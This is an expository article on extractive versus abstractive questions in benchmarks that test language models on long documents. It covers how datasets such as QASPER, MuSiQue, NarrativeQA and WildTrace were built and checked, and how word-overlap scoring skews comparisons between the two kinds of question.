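# Extractive and abstractive questions in tests of language models on long documents

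## What extractive and abstractive questions are

Researchers often test a language model on long documents, such as contracts, novels, research papers and companies' annual reports, by asking it questions about them and comparing its answers with reference answers. The questions fall into two broad kinds, extractive and abstractive. A single passage of the document states the answer to an extractive question, such as when a contract ends. To answer an abstractive question, such as whether a contract became stricter over three rounds of amendments, the model must infer the answer or put it together from several passages.

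Test designers generally expect abstractive questions to be harder, but a model can score lower on them for several reasons. It may miss some of the passages it needs, find them all but reason badly, or give a correct answer in words that the grading method fails to credit. Researchers sometimes use "extractive" and "abstractive" to describe the wording of an answer and sometimes to describe the work needed to reach it, so the same question can be extractive in one sense and abstractive in the other.

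### Basic terms

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so a novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, trace its growth from a few dozen tokens in early models to several hundred in BERT and a few thousand in GPT-3. The windows of later models grew from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and in one case 10 million. A Tolstoy-length novel of about 560,000 words now fits into a single input.

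There are two main ways to give a model a long document. In full-context reading, the model receives the whole document in its input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step first picks passages from the document, and the model answers from those passages alone. A RAG system can therefore fail at the search step, before the model reads anything, by missing the passage that contains the answer.

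In a planted-fact test, also called a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers insert a fact, such as a number or an odd sentence, into a long unrelated text and ask the model for it. The simplest version uses the plainest kind of extractive question, because one sentence holds the answer and the rest of the text is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues also describe harder versions, in which the model must recognise the planted passage by its meaning instead of by matching words, or must reason over several planted facts.

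A span is a continuous stretch of text copied from the document. If a contract reads "this agreement ends on 30 June 2027", then "30 June 2027" is a span, and "the middle of 2027" is a correct paraphrase but not a span.

### Two meanings of the same words

Researchers on question answering took the terms "extractive" and "abstractive" from automatic summarisation, where they were already standard. An extractive summariser builds a summary from sentences copied out of the text, while an abstractive summariser writes new sentences. In summarisation the distinction concerns only wording, so an extractive summary of a long report may take its sentences from twenty different pages.

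The terms kept that sense when applied to early question-answering datasets. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, the answer to each question is a short span of the accompanying text, so a program can grade a model by checking for an exact match or counting shared words. NarrativeQA, from 2018, covers books and film scripts, and the people who wrote its answers could use their own words. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) classes SQuAD as extractive and NarrativeQA as abstractive. It makes this comparison to introduce a new dataset of 272,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language, usually in about a paragraph.

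The labels "extractive" and "abstractive" describe whether the reference answer is copied or freely worded. They are a poor guide to how much reading a question takes. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, has questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, but Fan and colleagues still list it as extractive because each answer is a short span. NarrativeQA counts as abstractive, yet they report that its answers, which people were free to word themselves, are mostly short and extractive in practice. In their table comparing seven datasets, answers average 3.2 words in SQuAD and 4.7 in NarrativeQA, compared with 130.6 in ELI5.

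The form of the answer has some influence on what people ask. Fan and colleagues note that requiring copied answers excludes most "how" and "why" questions. Only 0.1% of HotpotQA's questions begin with "why", compared with 9.8% in NarrativeQA and 44.8% in ELI5. Datasets with copied answers therefore lean towards names, dates and places, which probably helps explain why "extractive", a term for copying, came to suggest an easy lookup.

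In tests of language models on long documents, "extractive" now often means that the answer is easy to look up. Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *LongBench v2*, describe extractive questions as those whose answers "are directly found in the material", and they criticise earlier tests for relying on them. Their own test has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, and they told question writers to avoid simple retrieval. The distinction between extractive and other questions here depends on how many passages a question needs and what the model must do with them, not on the form of the answer, because the model always picks an option instead of copying a span or writing a sentence.

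*ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "abstract questions" for questions that require synthesis across a document or a collection rather than retrieval of isolated facts. Its example asks for the main differences between two RAG systems and the strengths and limitations of each. The 869 questions in the dataset ask for a summary of one document, a comparison of two or more things, a list of everything under a theme, or an account of an event or state over a period of time. Each reference answer is a set of key points, 17 on average. A question can be abstractive in the evidence it requires even if a model copies all the wording of its answer from the sources.

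Even people who sort questions by the evidence they require draw the line in different places. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) contains three sets of instructions for generating questions about page images. One calls for facts from a single page. Another also calls for explicit information, but gives priority to questions that link two or more pages, for example by connecting a table header on one page to a row on the next. The third calls for calculation, comparison or counting, and requires that the answer not be visible as one continuous string. Under this scheme, a question can span several pages and still be extractive, and the sharper division is between extracting information and computing an answer. The definitions given earlier instead draw the line where one passage is no longer enough.

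### Four questions about one annual report

The form of an answer is distinct from the evidence needed to reach it. For example, suppose a pump manufacturer publishes a 200-page annual report, and a test designer writes four questions about it.

| Question | Evidence in the report | Reference answer | Answer form | Evidence demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) What was revenue in 2024? | Page 9: "Revenue for 2024 was $48 million." | $48 million | Copied | One passage |
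| (b) Which plant made the product that the company recalled? | Page 30: the company recalled its K4 pump. Page 112: the Dunmore plant makes the K4. | Dunmore | Copied | Two passages |
| (c) Why did the company close its Harwick plant? | Page 57: "The landlord would renew the lease only at twice the old price, so we closed Harwick." | The rent was too high | Freely worded | One passage |
| (d) By what percentage did revenue grow from 2023 to 2024? | Page 9: $48 million in 2024. Page 140: $40 million in 2023. | 20% | Newly worded | Two passages and a calculation |

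If the questions are sorted by the form of the answer, (a) and (b) are extractive and (c) and (d) are abstractive, but sorting by the evidence they require pairs (a) with (c) and (b) with (d). Only the revenue figure and the growth rate get the same label either way.

How the questions are sorted changes what a low score on "abstractive" questions can mean. If a model answers (c) with "the lease became unaffordable", it is right, but a grader that counts shared words will mark it down because the answer shares almost no words with the reference. That grading error lowers the abstractive score if questions are sorted by answer form, but the extractive score if they are sorted by evidence demand. In the second case, the abstractive score depends on whether the model connected page 30 with page 112 and did the arithmetic on pages 9 and 140.

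Questions (b) and (d) both need two passages, but in different ways. A reader who wants the growth rate knows from the start to look for revenue in 2023 and 2024, and can find the two figures in either order. The reader then calculates the increase, 48 − 40 = 8 million, and divides it by the 2023 figure to get 8 ÷ 40 = 0.20, or 20%. A reader who wants the plant must first learn that the recalled product was the K4, because page 112 lists products by plant and has no mention of a recall. Researchers call each step in such a chain a hop. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between parallel reasoning, in which a model gathers all the information and then reasons, and iterative reasoning, in which each step determines what to look for next. The difference matters for a RAG system because a search for "recalled product plant" is likely to find page 30 but may well miss page 112.

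The same question can also be extractive for one document and abstractive for another. If the chair's letter on page 2 of the report includes the sentence "revenue grew by 20%", question (d) becomes extractive because its answer can be copied. A test designer who overlooks that sentence will label the question abstractive, and a model that only finds and copies the sentence will appear to have done a calculation.

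Pearson, Hansen and Gordon (1979), in *The Effect of Background Knowledge on Young Children's Comprehension*, used this dependence on the text to check an earlier result. In their first experiment, second-grade children had done better on questions whose answers a passage about spiders stated than on questions whose answers they had to infer. The inference questions might simply have been harder, so the researchers rewrote the passage in two versions and asked twenty other children the same ten questions. Each version stated the answers to a different five questions and left out the relevant statements for the other five. The two sets of questions did differ in difficulty, but children still got about one more answer right out of five when the text stated the answers. The study is small, and the children had to fill the gaps from what they already knew about the world, which is a different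 task from collecting facts across a long text. But the design compares the same questions with and without stated answers, a control that a plain comparison of extractive with abstractive questions lacks.

### The older parallel in reading education

Teachers and test designers sorted questions by the source of the answer long before anyone tested language models this way. Pearson and colleagues took their categories from a 1978 scheme by Pearson and Johnson. If a text states that a king prohibited public meetings because he was afraid of an uprising, the question why he prohibited them is "textually explicit". The question why he feared an uprising is "scriptally implicit", because the reader must draw on background knowledge. Corwin's *Question-Answer Relationship Comparison Chart* includes a class between these, "text implicit", for answers that the reader must combine from several places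 in the text. The chart matches the classes to names that the reading researcher Taffy Raphael gave them for classroom use in the 1980s. A worksheet for pupils from the Iowa Reading Research Center (2023) explains that a "Right There" answer is in one place in the text and a "Think and Search" answer is in more than one. PIRLS, an international reading test for fourth-grade pupils, has four classes. *PIRLS 2026 Reading Assessment Framework*, by Sabatini, Kennedy and colleagues, gives 20% of the test to retrieving stated information, 30% to straightforward inference, 30% to interpreting and integrating ideas, and 20% to evaluating the text. According to PIRLS's *Results for Comprehension Processes*, items on retrieval and straightforward inference often concern a small portion of the text, and the other items larger portions or all of it. However, the sorting rule mixes wording with evidence,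 because an item counts as straightforward inference if it paraphrases the text, and also if it uses the text's exact words but the answer lies in several places. The closed plant and the recalled pump would therefore fall into the same class.

A dataset for language models inherited this mixture. In *Fantastic Questions and Where to Find Them*, Xu, Ritchie and colleagues (2022) had people with training in education or psychology write 10,580 questions about 278 fairy tales and label each one explicit or implicit. Explicit questions, 74.5% of the total, are answered by a span of the story. Implicit questions require "either reformulating language or making inference", so a reworded fact and a real inference get the same label. In one tale, magic apples give a princess horns, and a foreign doctor arrives to cure her. The question "Who will the foreign doctor turn out to be?" is labeled explicit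 because the answer, "the Lad", is a phrase in the story, even though the question calls for a prediction and the annotators traced it to two sections of the tale. The question of how the princess felt about her horns is labeled implicit, with "upset", "angry" or "horrified" accepted as answers, and it relies on one section.

### Answer form and evidence in QASPER

The two meanings can differ considerably in practice, as they do in QASPER, a dataset of 5,049 questions about 1,585 research papers on language processing. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) describes how annotators recorded the form of the answer to each answerable question and the paragraphs, tables or figures that supported it. Of the answers, 51.8% are extractive, 24.2% abstractive and 13.9% yes or no, while 10.2% of cases are unanswerable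 from the paper. "Abstractive" here means only that the annotator wrote the answer in new words. These answers average 15.6 words, compared with 14.4 for the copied ones, so the label is not evidence that they condense more material.

Some copied answers appear to draw on more than one paragraph. In the evidence records, 55.5% of answerable questions with text-only evidence needed more than one paragraph, but freely worded and yes/no answers make up only about 42% of the answerable cases. Even if all of those needed several paragraphs, copied answers would still have to account for the rest. The comparison is rough, because the 42% includes answers that rest on tables and figures and the 55.5% does not. Annotators could select more than one span for a copied answer, and Dasigi and colleagues joined the spans with commas. For example, the answer to a question about which dialogue attributes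 a paper analysed is a list of copied terms.

Yes/no answers are neither extractive nor abstractive. A yes or no can depend on a single sentence or on an argument that runs through the paper. In 3.0% of the answerable cases, the annotators marked no evidence because the answer was "no" and the only support for it was that the paper never mentions the thing in question. To be certain of such an answer, a reader has to check the whole paper, so some of the shortest answers in the dataset require checking the most text.

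The 55.5% also depends on what counts as a passage. Dasigi and colleagues counted paragraphs, and Xu and colleagues counted story sections of about 150 words. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* counts pages in its question-writing instructions. A question that needs two facts from neighbouring paragraphs on the same page is multi-passage in QASPER but single-page under those instructions, although the reader's task is the same. A count of passages also doesn't measure what share of the document the evidence takes up or how far apart it lies. Dasigi and colleagues presented QASPER as a test of complex reasoning over whole papers, but Wang and colleagues, who built their dataset around document-wide synthesis, list it among earlier datasets with other aims, such as looking up local evidence.

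## How the two kinds of question are written and checked

Some researchers collect questions first and label them afterwards, as Dasigi and colleagues did for QASPER. Others aim to write abstractive questions, and must then show that questions meant to require several passages actually do. This is hard because a question can appear to take two steps even when one paragraph contains the whole answer.

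### Questions from people who had not read the paper

Dasigi and colleagues split the work between two groups of people who regularly read papers on language processing. The first group, of 25 people, wrote the questions. Each writer chose papers of interest, saw only the title and abstract, and asked questions that the abstract did not answer but the full paper probably would. In 94% of cases the writer had never seen the abstract before. People who write questions with a passage in front of them tend to reuse its words, so a model can find the passage by matching words. These writers had not seen the body of the paper, so they could not copy its wording.

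A second group of 51 people, recruited through a qualifying exam, answered the questions from the full paper. For each question, the annotator:

1. decided whether the paper answers it
2. marked the smallest set of paragraphs, figures or tables that contains the answer, choosing text over figures and tables where possible
3. wrote a concise answer
4. declared whether that answer was copied from the evidence, a yes or no, or in the annotator's own words.

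The passages from step 2 are usually called gold evidence, meaning that annotators have marked them as sufficient to answer the question. The extractive and abstractive labels come from step 4 alone.

A question can have more than one sufficient set of passages, but the annotators recorded only one. If several paragraphs could serve, they were told to prefer those that answered the question adequately and then those that came earliest. For example, when a paper names its dataset in section 2 and again in section 5, they record only the first mention. The gold evidence therefore shows where an answer can be found, but other passages may also contain it.

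More than one person answered about 44% of the questions, so their agreement could be measured. Annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable, and 84% of the time on whether the evidence was text or a figure. They agreed less on which passages to mark as evidence. For test questions with at least three answers, Dasigi and colleagues compared one annotator's evidence with that of the others and found an overlap score of 71.6 out of 100.

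They also read 273 answers to 100 sampled questions and judged 207 of the answers (75.8%) to be correct. That is a high error rate for reference answers, but 98 of the 100 questions had at least one correct answer, so a grader who compares a model's answer with every reference and keeps the best match will usually have a correct reference. This is why almost all the questions in the test portion have several references. The errors matter more for anyone sorting questions by label, since an annotator who misread the paper may also have marked the wrong evidence or declared the wrong form.

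### Chains of single facts

A direct way to make a question that needs two passages is to join two facts, as in the earlier question about which plant made the recalled pump. Crowd workers wrote two-step questions like this for HotpotQA, but many of them can be answered in one step. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that reasoned in a single step. It scored 67 out of 100 on token F1, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference, which was about as good as the best multi-step models of the time. They also showed people only some of the paragraphs that a question was supposed to need, and these people still answered over 80% of the questions. The model is long out of date, but later models can take the same shortcuts because the questions allow them.

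Min and colleagues trace the problem to questions that ask for a very specific type of thing, and to documents that repeat the necessary facts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the first from HotpotQA. The question asks about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A reader is supposed to first identify the author as Kurt Vonnegut. However, the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can answer without that step.

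Suppose a model gets each step of a chain right with probability p, independently of the other steps, so that it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last step correctly without the earlier results with probability r. Skipping the earlier steps is the better strategy whenever r is greater than pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and four steps, pᵏ is about 0.66, so a model that can guess the last step 70% of the time does better by ignoring the first three. Skipping is more likely to be the better strategy on longer chains, because pᵏ falls with every added step and r does not.

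Trivedi and colleagues designed their dataset, MuSiQue, to keep r low. They started with single-fact questions from five existing datasets based largely on Wikipedia, and removed those that looked faulty because none of five trained models could get any part of the answer. They then looked for pairs in which the answer to the first question is a name that appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

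Each pair then had to pass two filters. For the follow-up question, the researchers blanked out the linking name and gave a model the correct paragraph mixed with nine similar but irrelevant ones. If the model could still answer "Who succeeded ___?", the follow-up did not depend on the opening question, and they dropped it. For the opening question, they gave the model no paragraph and dropped the question if the model answered from memory or by guessing. The model could answer most follow-up questions without the linking name, so only 26.5% of them passed, compared with 74.5% of opening questions.

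The researchers linked the surviving pairs into chains of up to four steps, and 17 selected crowd workers rewrote each chain as one natural question. The workers also discarded the roughly 8% of chains in which the linking name referred to two different things. This produced 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs to read. Each final answer is the answer to the last single-fact question in the chain, so it is a span copied from the text. MuSiQue's answers are therefore extractive, although its questions are abstractive in the evidence they require readers to combine. The 20 paragraphs, each at most 300 words, are together much shorter than a novel or an annual report.

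Passing these filters shows only that the models used could not find a shortcut. When Trivedi and colleagues retrained the filtering models on the finished dataset and applied them to its validation questions, 79% of the follow-up questions passed. In the rest, the better-trained models could bypass the chain. Passing a filter built on models from 2021 is weak evidence that a model from 2026 cannot find a shortcut.

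They also made an unanswerable version of each question by choosing one step and making sure that no paragraph contained its answer. A model that takes shortcuts tends to answer both versions, while one that works through every step should detect that an answer is missing. One of the researchers checked 50 of these questions by hand and agreed with the label, answerable or unanswerable, on 45.

### Questions written from a summary

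Another approach is to have people write questions without seeing the document. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, wanted questions that require understanding a whole story, because a reader could answer most questions in earlier datasets by matching words near the answer. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes the procedure. The researchers kept only books and film scripts that had a summary on Wikipedia. Crowd workers wrote questions and answers from the summary, without reading the book or script. A different worker then wrote a second answer to each question that seemed answerable. This produced 46,765 questions about 1,567 works.

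The argument for writing questions from summaries is that a summary sentence condenses many pages, so a question based on it is unlikely to be answered by one short passage. That is plausible for "why does the hero leave home?" but much less so for "what is the hero's sister called?" Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) note in *QuALITY* that more than 60% of NarrativeQA's questions are "what" or "who" questions, and that most of the works are famous, so models' training data probably included discussions of them. Nobody finds the relevant passages in the book as part of the procedure, so nobody knows how many passages a given question needs.

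For *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) checked the 177 books in NarrativeQA's test set by hand. Eight had a summary that did not match the book, which left 320 questions that a reader could not answer from the text. Another 20 were plays and 11 were not narratives. Many files also contained web formatting, licence terms and other text from outside the story. Removing these 39 books and all the film scripts left 138 books with 4,223 questions.

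They then used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find and correct bad questions and answers. Some questions had misspelled names or poor grammar. Others assumed something false about the story or had no answer in the summary. A reference answer counted as invalid if it was inaccurate, incomplete or irrelevant. The model changed 1,608 items, or 38%, but fewer than that were faulty, because many changes only reworded items that people considered acceptable. Two annotators checked 583 of the original questions and accepted about 80% and 85% of them, so at least one question in seven still had a problem.

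The annotators judged about 95% of the corrections right when the model had changed only the question or only the answer, but only 65% when it had changed both. Bonomo and colleagues therefore dropped the 308 items where both had changed. They also removed some duplicates, leaving 3,785 questions. Faulty items partly explain low scores on the original NarrativeQA, and the cleaned version removes many of them. However, the model checked each item against the summary, not the book, so the cleaning does not show whether a question needs one passage or many.

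### Expert writers and difficulty filters

More recent tests often use educated writers who have read the documents, and keep only questions that prove difficult. For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues recruited 97 people who held or were studying for degrees at top universities. Each uploaded documents they had read or used, and wrote a multiple-choice question with four options, the right answer and the supporting evidence. The instructions ruled out simple lookups, long counting exercises, trick questions and questions that need specialist knowledge.

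Each question then went to three fairly small models. If all three answered correctly, the writer had to revise it. Otherwise it went to one of 24 expert reviewers, who tried to answer it with a search tool. A question was too easy if the reviewer got it right within three minutes, and reviewers could give up after 15. The reviewer also checked that the answer was objective and fully correct. Writers earned 100 yuan for each question that passed, plus a bonus of 50 for especially hard ones. In a final sample of 70 questions, the researchers found 68 completely correct, and for 67 they could not find the answer on Google within 15 minutes.

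The filter is loose because it rejects a question only when all three models answer it correctly. If each model had an independent 80% chance of getting a simple lookup right, all three would succeed only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the rest of these lookups would go on to the human reviewer. The models also had a window of 128,000 tokens, and the researchers cut the middle out of anything longer. Of the 503 final questions, 108 have texts of more than 128,000 words, so the filtering models were not given the whole document. Some of these questions may have passed because the answer was in the missing part rather than because they were hard to reason about.

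Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, used a similar method for AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions on groups of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens each. Company documents are the subject of 63 questions. Undergraduates wrote the questions, which they could test on three weaker models and had to make hard enough for those models to fail. The company did not give them access to the best models of the time, because questions written to defeat one leading model would make it unfair to compare that model with the others.

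Human testers then answered every question from the same documents. Individual testers typically got 40% to 60% right on the first attempt, but they largely agreed with the reference answers once they saw them. At least one tester also had to answer each question correctly without seeing the reference answer. This is a stronger check than agreement afterwards, since a tester who is shown a reasonable answer may accept it without noticing a passage that contradicts it.

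Pang and colleagues used time to measure difficulty. For QuALITY, they hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read articles of about 5,000 tokens and write multiple-choice questions that draw on several parts of the text. Five other people read each question and its options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more seconds to choose an answer. A separate group of three to five people read the whole article and answered without a time limit.

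A question stayed in the dataset if most of the untimed readers chose the same answer and most considered the question answerable and unambiguous. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. The timed answers were used only to sort these questions. Those that most timed readers got wrong form a hard subset, which makes up 49.9% of the dataset. The full dataset still includes questions that people could answer by skimming, so only a score on the hard subset excludes them.

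The untimed readers also estimated how much of the article each question required. They judged that 81.3% of the hard questions and 73.9% of the easy ones needed at least a long paragraph or two, while nearly a fifth of the hard questions needed only a sentence or two. The readers often disagreed on these ratings, but the small difference suggests that a question people can't answer in 45 seconds doesn't necessarily require combining many passages. It may depend on a single sentence that is hard to find or easy to misread.

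Difficulty filters also complicate comparisons between the two kinds of question. If researchers keep only the abstractive questions that models failed but leave the extractive questions unfiltered, similar models will score lower on the abstractive set even if the two kinds were equally hard before filtering. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to both.

### Questions that models draft

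Reading a 200,000-token text to write one question is slow, so researchers now leave much of the drafting to models. For *LongBench Pro*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave real documents in English and Chinese to leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models drafted three candidate questions for each document, each with an answer, a rationale for the design and a worked solution. A human annotator checked the candidates and chose the best one, or moved on to another document if none was good enough. An expert then reviewed each accepted question.

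Answers then went through a second review. Two annotators checked each part of the reference answer, then looked through five models' answers for anything the reference had missed. The review used both people and models because people are good at judging whether a proposed item belongs in an answer, as Chen, Wu and colleagues found, but models are better at coming up with items to consider. Checking the models' answers matters most for abstractive questions that ask for a list, where an incomplete reference would penalise a model for being thorough.

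LongBench Pro labels every question "full" or "partial", which is close to the distinction between abstractive and extractive questions. A "full" question requires combining evidence from several distant parts of the text, while a "partial" question depends mainly on one area. The label comes from the task that the model was told to write a question for, and an annotator confirms it with the help of the model's rationale. In an audit of 300 questions, 97.3% had fully correct answers and 99.3% had correct labels for language, length, task and context. But the construction steps do not include removing a passage to see whether the question becomes unanswerable. An annotator who follows the model's rationale sees the passages that the model used, and could easily miss a sentence elsewhere that gives the answer outright.

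Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, avoid that problem by having a model write the documents too. Their dataset, CHASE-QA, has 671 questions and was made without human annotators. One model invents a person with a question, such as a graduate student in New York who wants to know how to refuse a rent increase. It writes an answer with several points and assigns the points to different documents. It also creates misleading material by answering similar questions, such as how to raise the rent on a sublet flat. It then writes the documents around all these points.

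A second model checks the results piece by piece to confirm that none of the misleading points helps to answer the real question, that every point of the answer appears in the documents, and that no document contains any other relevant information. These checks are possible because the documents are written for the test and fairly short. They are also less realistic, since nobody has a practical need to read them, and a model's writing may be more orderly than real leases and government guidance.

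### Finding the evidence before writing the question

In *WildTrace*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order by first finding scattered evidence that a real document already contains, and only then writing a question. They argue that when researchers insert facts into a text or assemble a chain for the test, the evidence may stand out by its position, wording or style. They use 214 long texts, a mix of technical incident reports and lesser-known fiction in English and Chinese.

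They first cut each text into overlapping sections. They then use language models to help record the people, events, dates and quotations in each section and link related records, keeping a link only if the text supports it. Next, they search this network for useful patterns, such as several causes of one accident or two cases that a reader could compare. Finally, they write the question, the reference answer and a list of points for grading.

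One question about a work of fiction of roughly 950,000 tokens asks for a comparison of two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. Near the start, Jack Tanerton appears to have sailed in defiance of a refusal, because Aunt Dean burned the letter that contained it. Four fifths of the way through, Mamie Lee returns with a child and cannot prove she is married until James West arrives with the certificate. A full answer has to draw on both the early and the late passages to explain that deliberate suppression caused the first misunderstanding, while missing papers and failed contact caused the second.

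Chen, Liu and colleagues ran nine checks on each candidate. Several of them test directly whether a question needs all its evidence:

- They removed each clue in turn, and rejected the question if the remaining clues still settled the answer.
- They gave a model each clue on its own, and rejected the question if any single one was enough.
- They gave strong models all the clues together, and required them to recover the core of the answer.
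- They asked strong models the question without the document, and rejected it if they could answer.

Other checks confirmed that the text supports each fact, that the clues are far enough apart, and that the grading points reward only what the answer needs. Human reviewers then inspected the remaining candidates. Of 3,506 candidates, 481 (13.7%) survived. Testing the questions without the document was enough to reject 38%, even though the researchers had chosen little-known fiction. This gives a rough idea of how many questions answerable without the document may remain in untested datasets about famous books.

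### Checks for each label

Taken together, these projects suggest a short list of conditions that a question should meet before anyone relies on its label.

| Kind of question | Condition | How to test it | Where researchers have done so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | One passage is enough | Give a reader that passage alone | QASPER, by the annotator's judgement |
| Extractive | The answer is unique | Look for passages that support a different answer | LongBench v2 and QuALITY, through human review |
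| Abstractive | No single passage is enough | Give each evidence passage alone, and remove each in turn | WildTrace; MuSiQue, by blanking out linking names |
| Abstractive | The evidence is complete | Give all the evidence passages together, and search the rest of the text for anything that changes the answer | WildTrace for the first test; CHASE-QA for both |
| Abstractive, and preferably extractive too | Closed-book answering fails | Ask the question without the document | WildTrace; MuSiQue, for opening questions |

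Question (a) about the pump manufacturer's annual report asks for revenue in 2024, and page 9 alone gives the answer, $48 million. A checker has to look for other revenue figures to confirm that the answer is unique. If page 150 gives $46 million for 2024 "excluding discontinued operations", the question has two defensible answers and needs rewording. Question (c) asks why the company closed its Harwick plant, and on page 57 the company blames the rent. If the chair's letter also mentions falling orders, the question becomes abstractive, because a complete answer has to combine the two passages.

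Question (b), on which plant made the recalled pump, may not need both page 30 and page 112. If Dunmore were the only plant left after Harwick closed, page 112 would list only Dunmore, and a model could answer correctly without finding the recall. Blanking out the pump's name, as in MuSiQue, would expose this, because "Which plant makes ___?" would still have an obvious answer. The question about the satirical novel has the same weakness.

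Question (d), on revenue growth, shows a limit of testing only the marked evidence. A reader with only page 9 or only page 140 cannot calculate the growth rate, so the question passes the test for needing more than one passage. It would still pass if the chair's letter stated the 20% outright, as in the earlier example, because removing the marked pages one at a time does not reveal an unmarked passage. A checker would have to remove both pages and ask the question about the other 198. If a model still answers 20%, the evidence also appears elsewhere. MuSiQue's unanswerable twins apply the same idea by removing every paragraph that contains the answer to one step.

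The evidence for question (d) could also be incomplete. Suppose a note on page 95 corrects the company's 2023 revenue from $40 million to $42 million. The growth rate would then be (48 − 42) ÷ 42, or about 14%, but a model that read the whole report and gave that answer would be marked wrong because the reference answer is 20%. A reader given only pages 9 and 140 would also get 20%, so someone has to search the rest of the report to find the mistake.

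A closed-book test would probably reveal no problem with questions about an invented company, but many real tests use the reports of well-known companies. A model may remember their revenue from news articles and can then calculate the growth rate without the report. It can also guess the answer to question (c), since "costs were too high" is a plausible reason for any company to close a plant, and a lenient grader might accept it. A closed-book test catches lucky guesses as well as memory, but the result applies only to the models that took it, so researchers have to repeat it for newer models, which may have seen the documents or the test questions in training.

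## How answers are scored, and what scoring does to the comparison

A test needs a rule for deciding whether an answer is right. If that rule is stricter for one kind of question than for the other, the scores will differ even when a model handles both kinds equally well.

### Exact match and token F1

The two most familiar rules compare the words of an answer with the words of a reference. The researchers behind *SQuAD* (2016) defined both for short copied answers, and others later carried them over to freely worded ones. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words in any order. It combines two quantities:

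- precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A test's score is the average F1 over its questions.

Suppose the reference answer for the pump manufacturer's revenue is "48 million dollars" and a model answers "48 million". Both words in the model's answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. It contains two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is (2 × 1 × 2/3) ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, while exact match is 0.

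Suppose the reference answer is "revenue grew 20 percent" and the model answers "it rose by a fifth". The model's answer is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. The wrong answer "revenue grew 30 percent" scores 0.75 because three of its four words match.

F1 also penalises length. It equals twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the answer and the reference. The answer "According to the annual report, revenue for 2024 was 48 million dollars" to the first question has 11 countable words, of which three match. Its score is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43, about half the score of the less complete "48 million".

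People lose points even when they copy their answers from the same paragraph. On SQuAD, one person's answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 against other people's answers. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

### Why freely worded answers lose more

A copied answer can only use words from the text, which limits how much it can vary. Two readers who find the same sentence will usually copy much the same words from it, but if they explain in their own words why a factory closed, their answers may share almost none.

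Suppose a model answers 80% of each kind of question correctly, and its correct answers average an F1 of 0.9 when copied and 0.5 when freely worded. If its wrong answers score zero, the model will score 72 on questions with copied answers and 40 on those with freely worded answers, and the whole 32-point gap comes from wording. The same effect applies to people, who also score lower on QASPER's freely worded answers than on its copied ones.

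MuSiQue's multi-step questions largely avoid this penalty for wording because their answers are copied from the text. In a dataset where the questions that need several passages also have freely worded answers, both their difficulty and their wording lower F1, and the two effects can't be separated using F1 alone.

### Several reference answers

One remedy is to collect several reference answers and score each response against the one it matches best, as the SQuAD researchers did. This helps only if the references differ. Bonomo and colleagues cite a NarrativeQA question about why a man left his estate to his nephew when he preferred his niece. Both reference answers are "Because that was tradition".

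A bad reference can also reward a wrong answer. Another NarrativeQA question asks how a character travels away from Oxford. One reference was "On a train", but the other was "All of the undergraduate students" until Bonomo and colleagues corrected it. A model that gave the second answer would have earned full marks. Because an answer is scored on its best match, extra references can raise its score but never lower it, so a fair comparison needs the same number of references for extractive and abstractive questions.

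Cleaning does not remove the problem entirely. *LitSeg* (2026), which tests a way of dividing books into passages for search, includes a manual audit of its benchmarks, including LiteraryQA. The audit found reference answers that were narrow or incomplete, and others that took a phrase literally and missed its meaning in the story. Incomplete and overly literal references are likely to affect abstractive questions most, because their answers have more parts to leave out and more room for interpretation.

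### Model judges

A model judge takes the question, the reference answer and the answer being scored, and marks that answer right or wrong. It can accept "it rose by a fifth" when the reference is "revenue grew 20 percent", whereas a metric that counts shared words would give that answer zero because the two phrases have no words in common.

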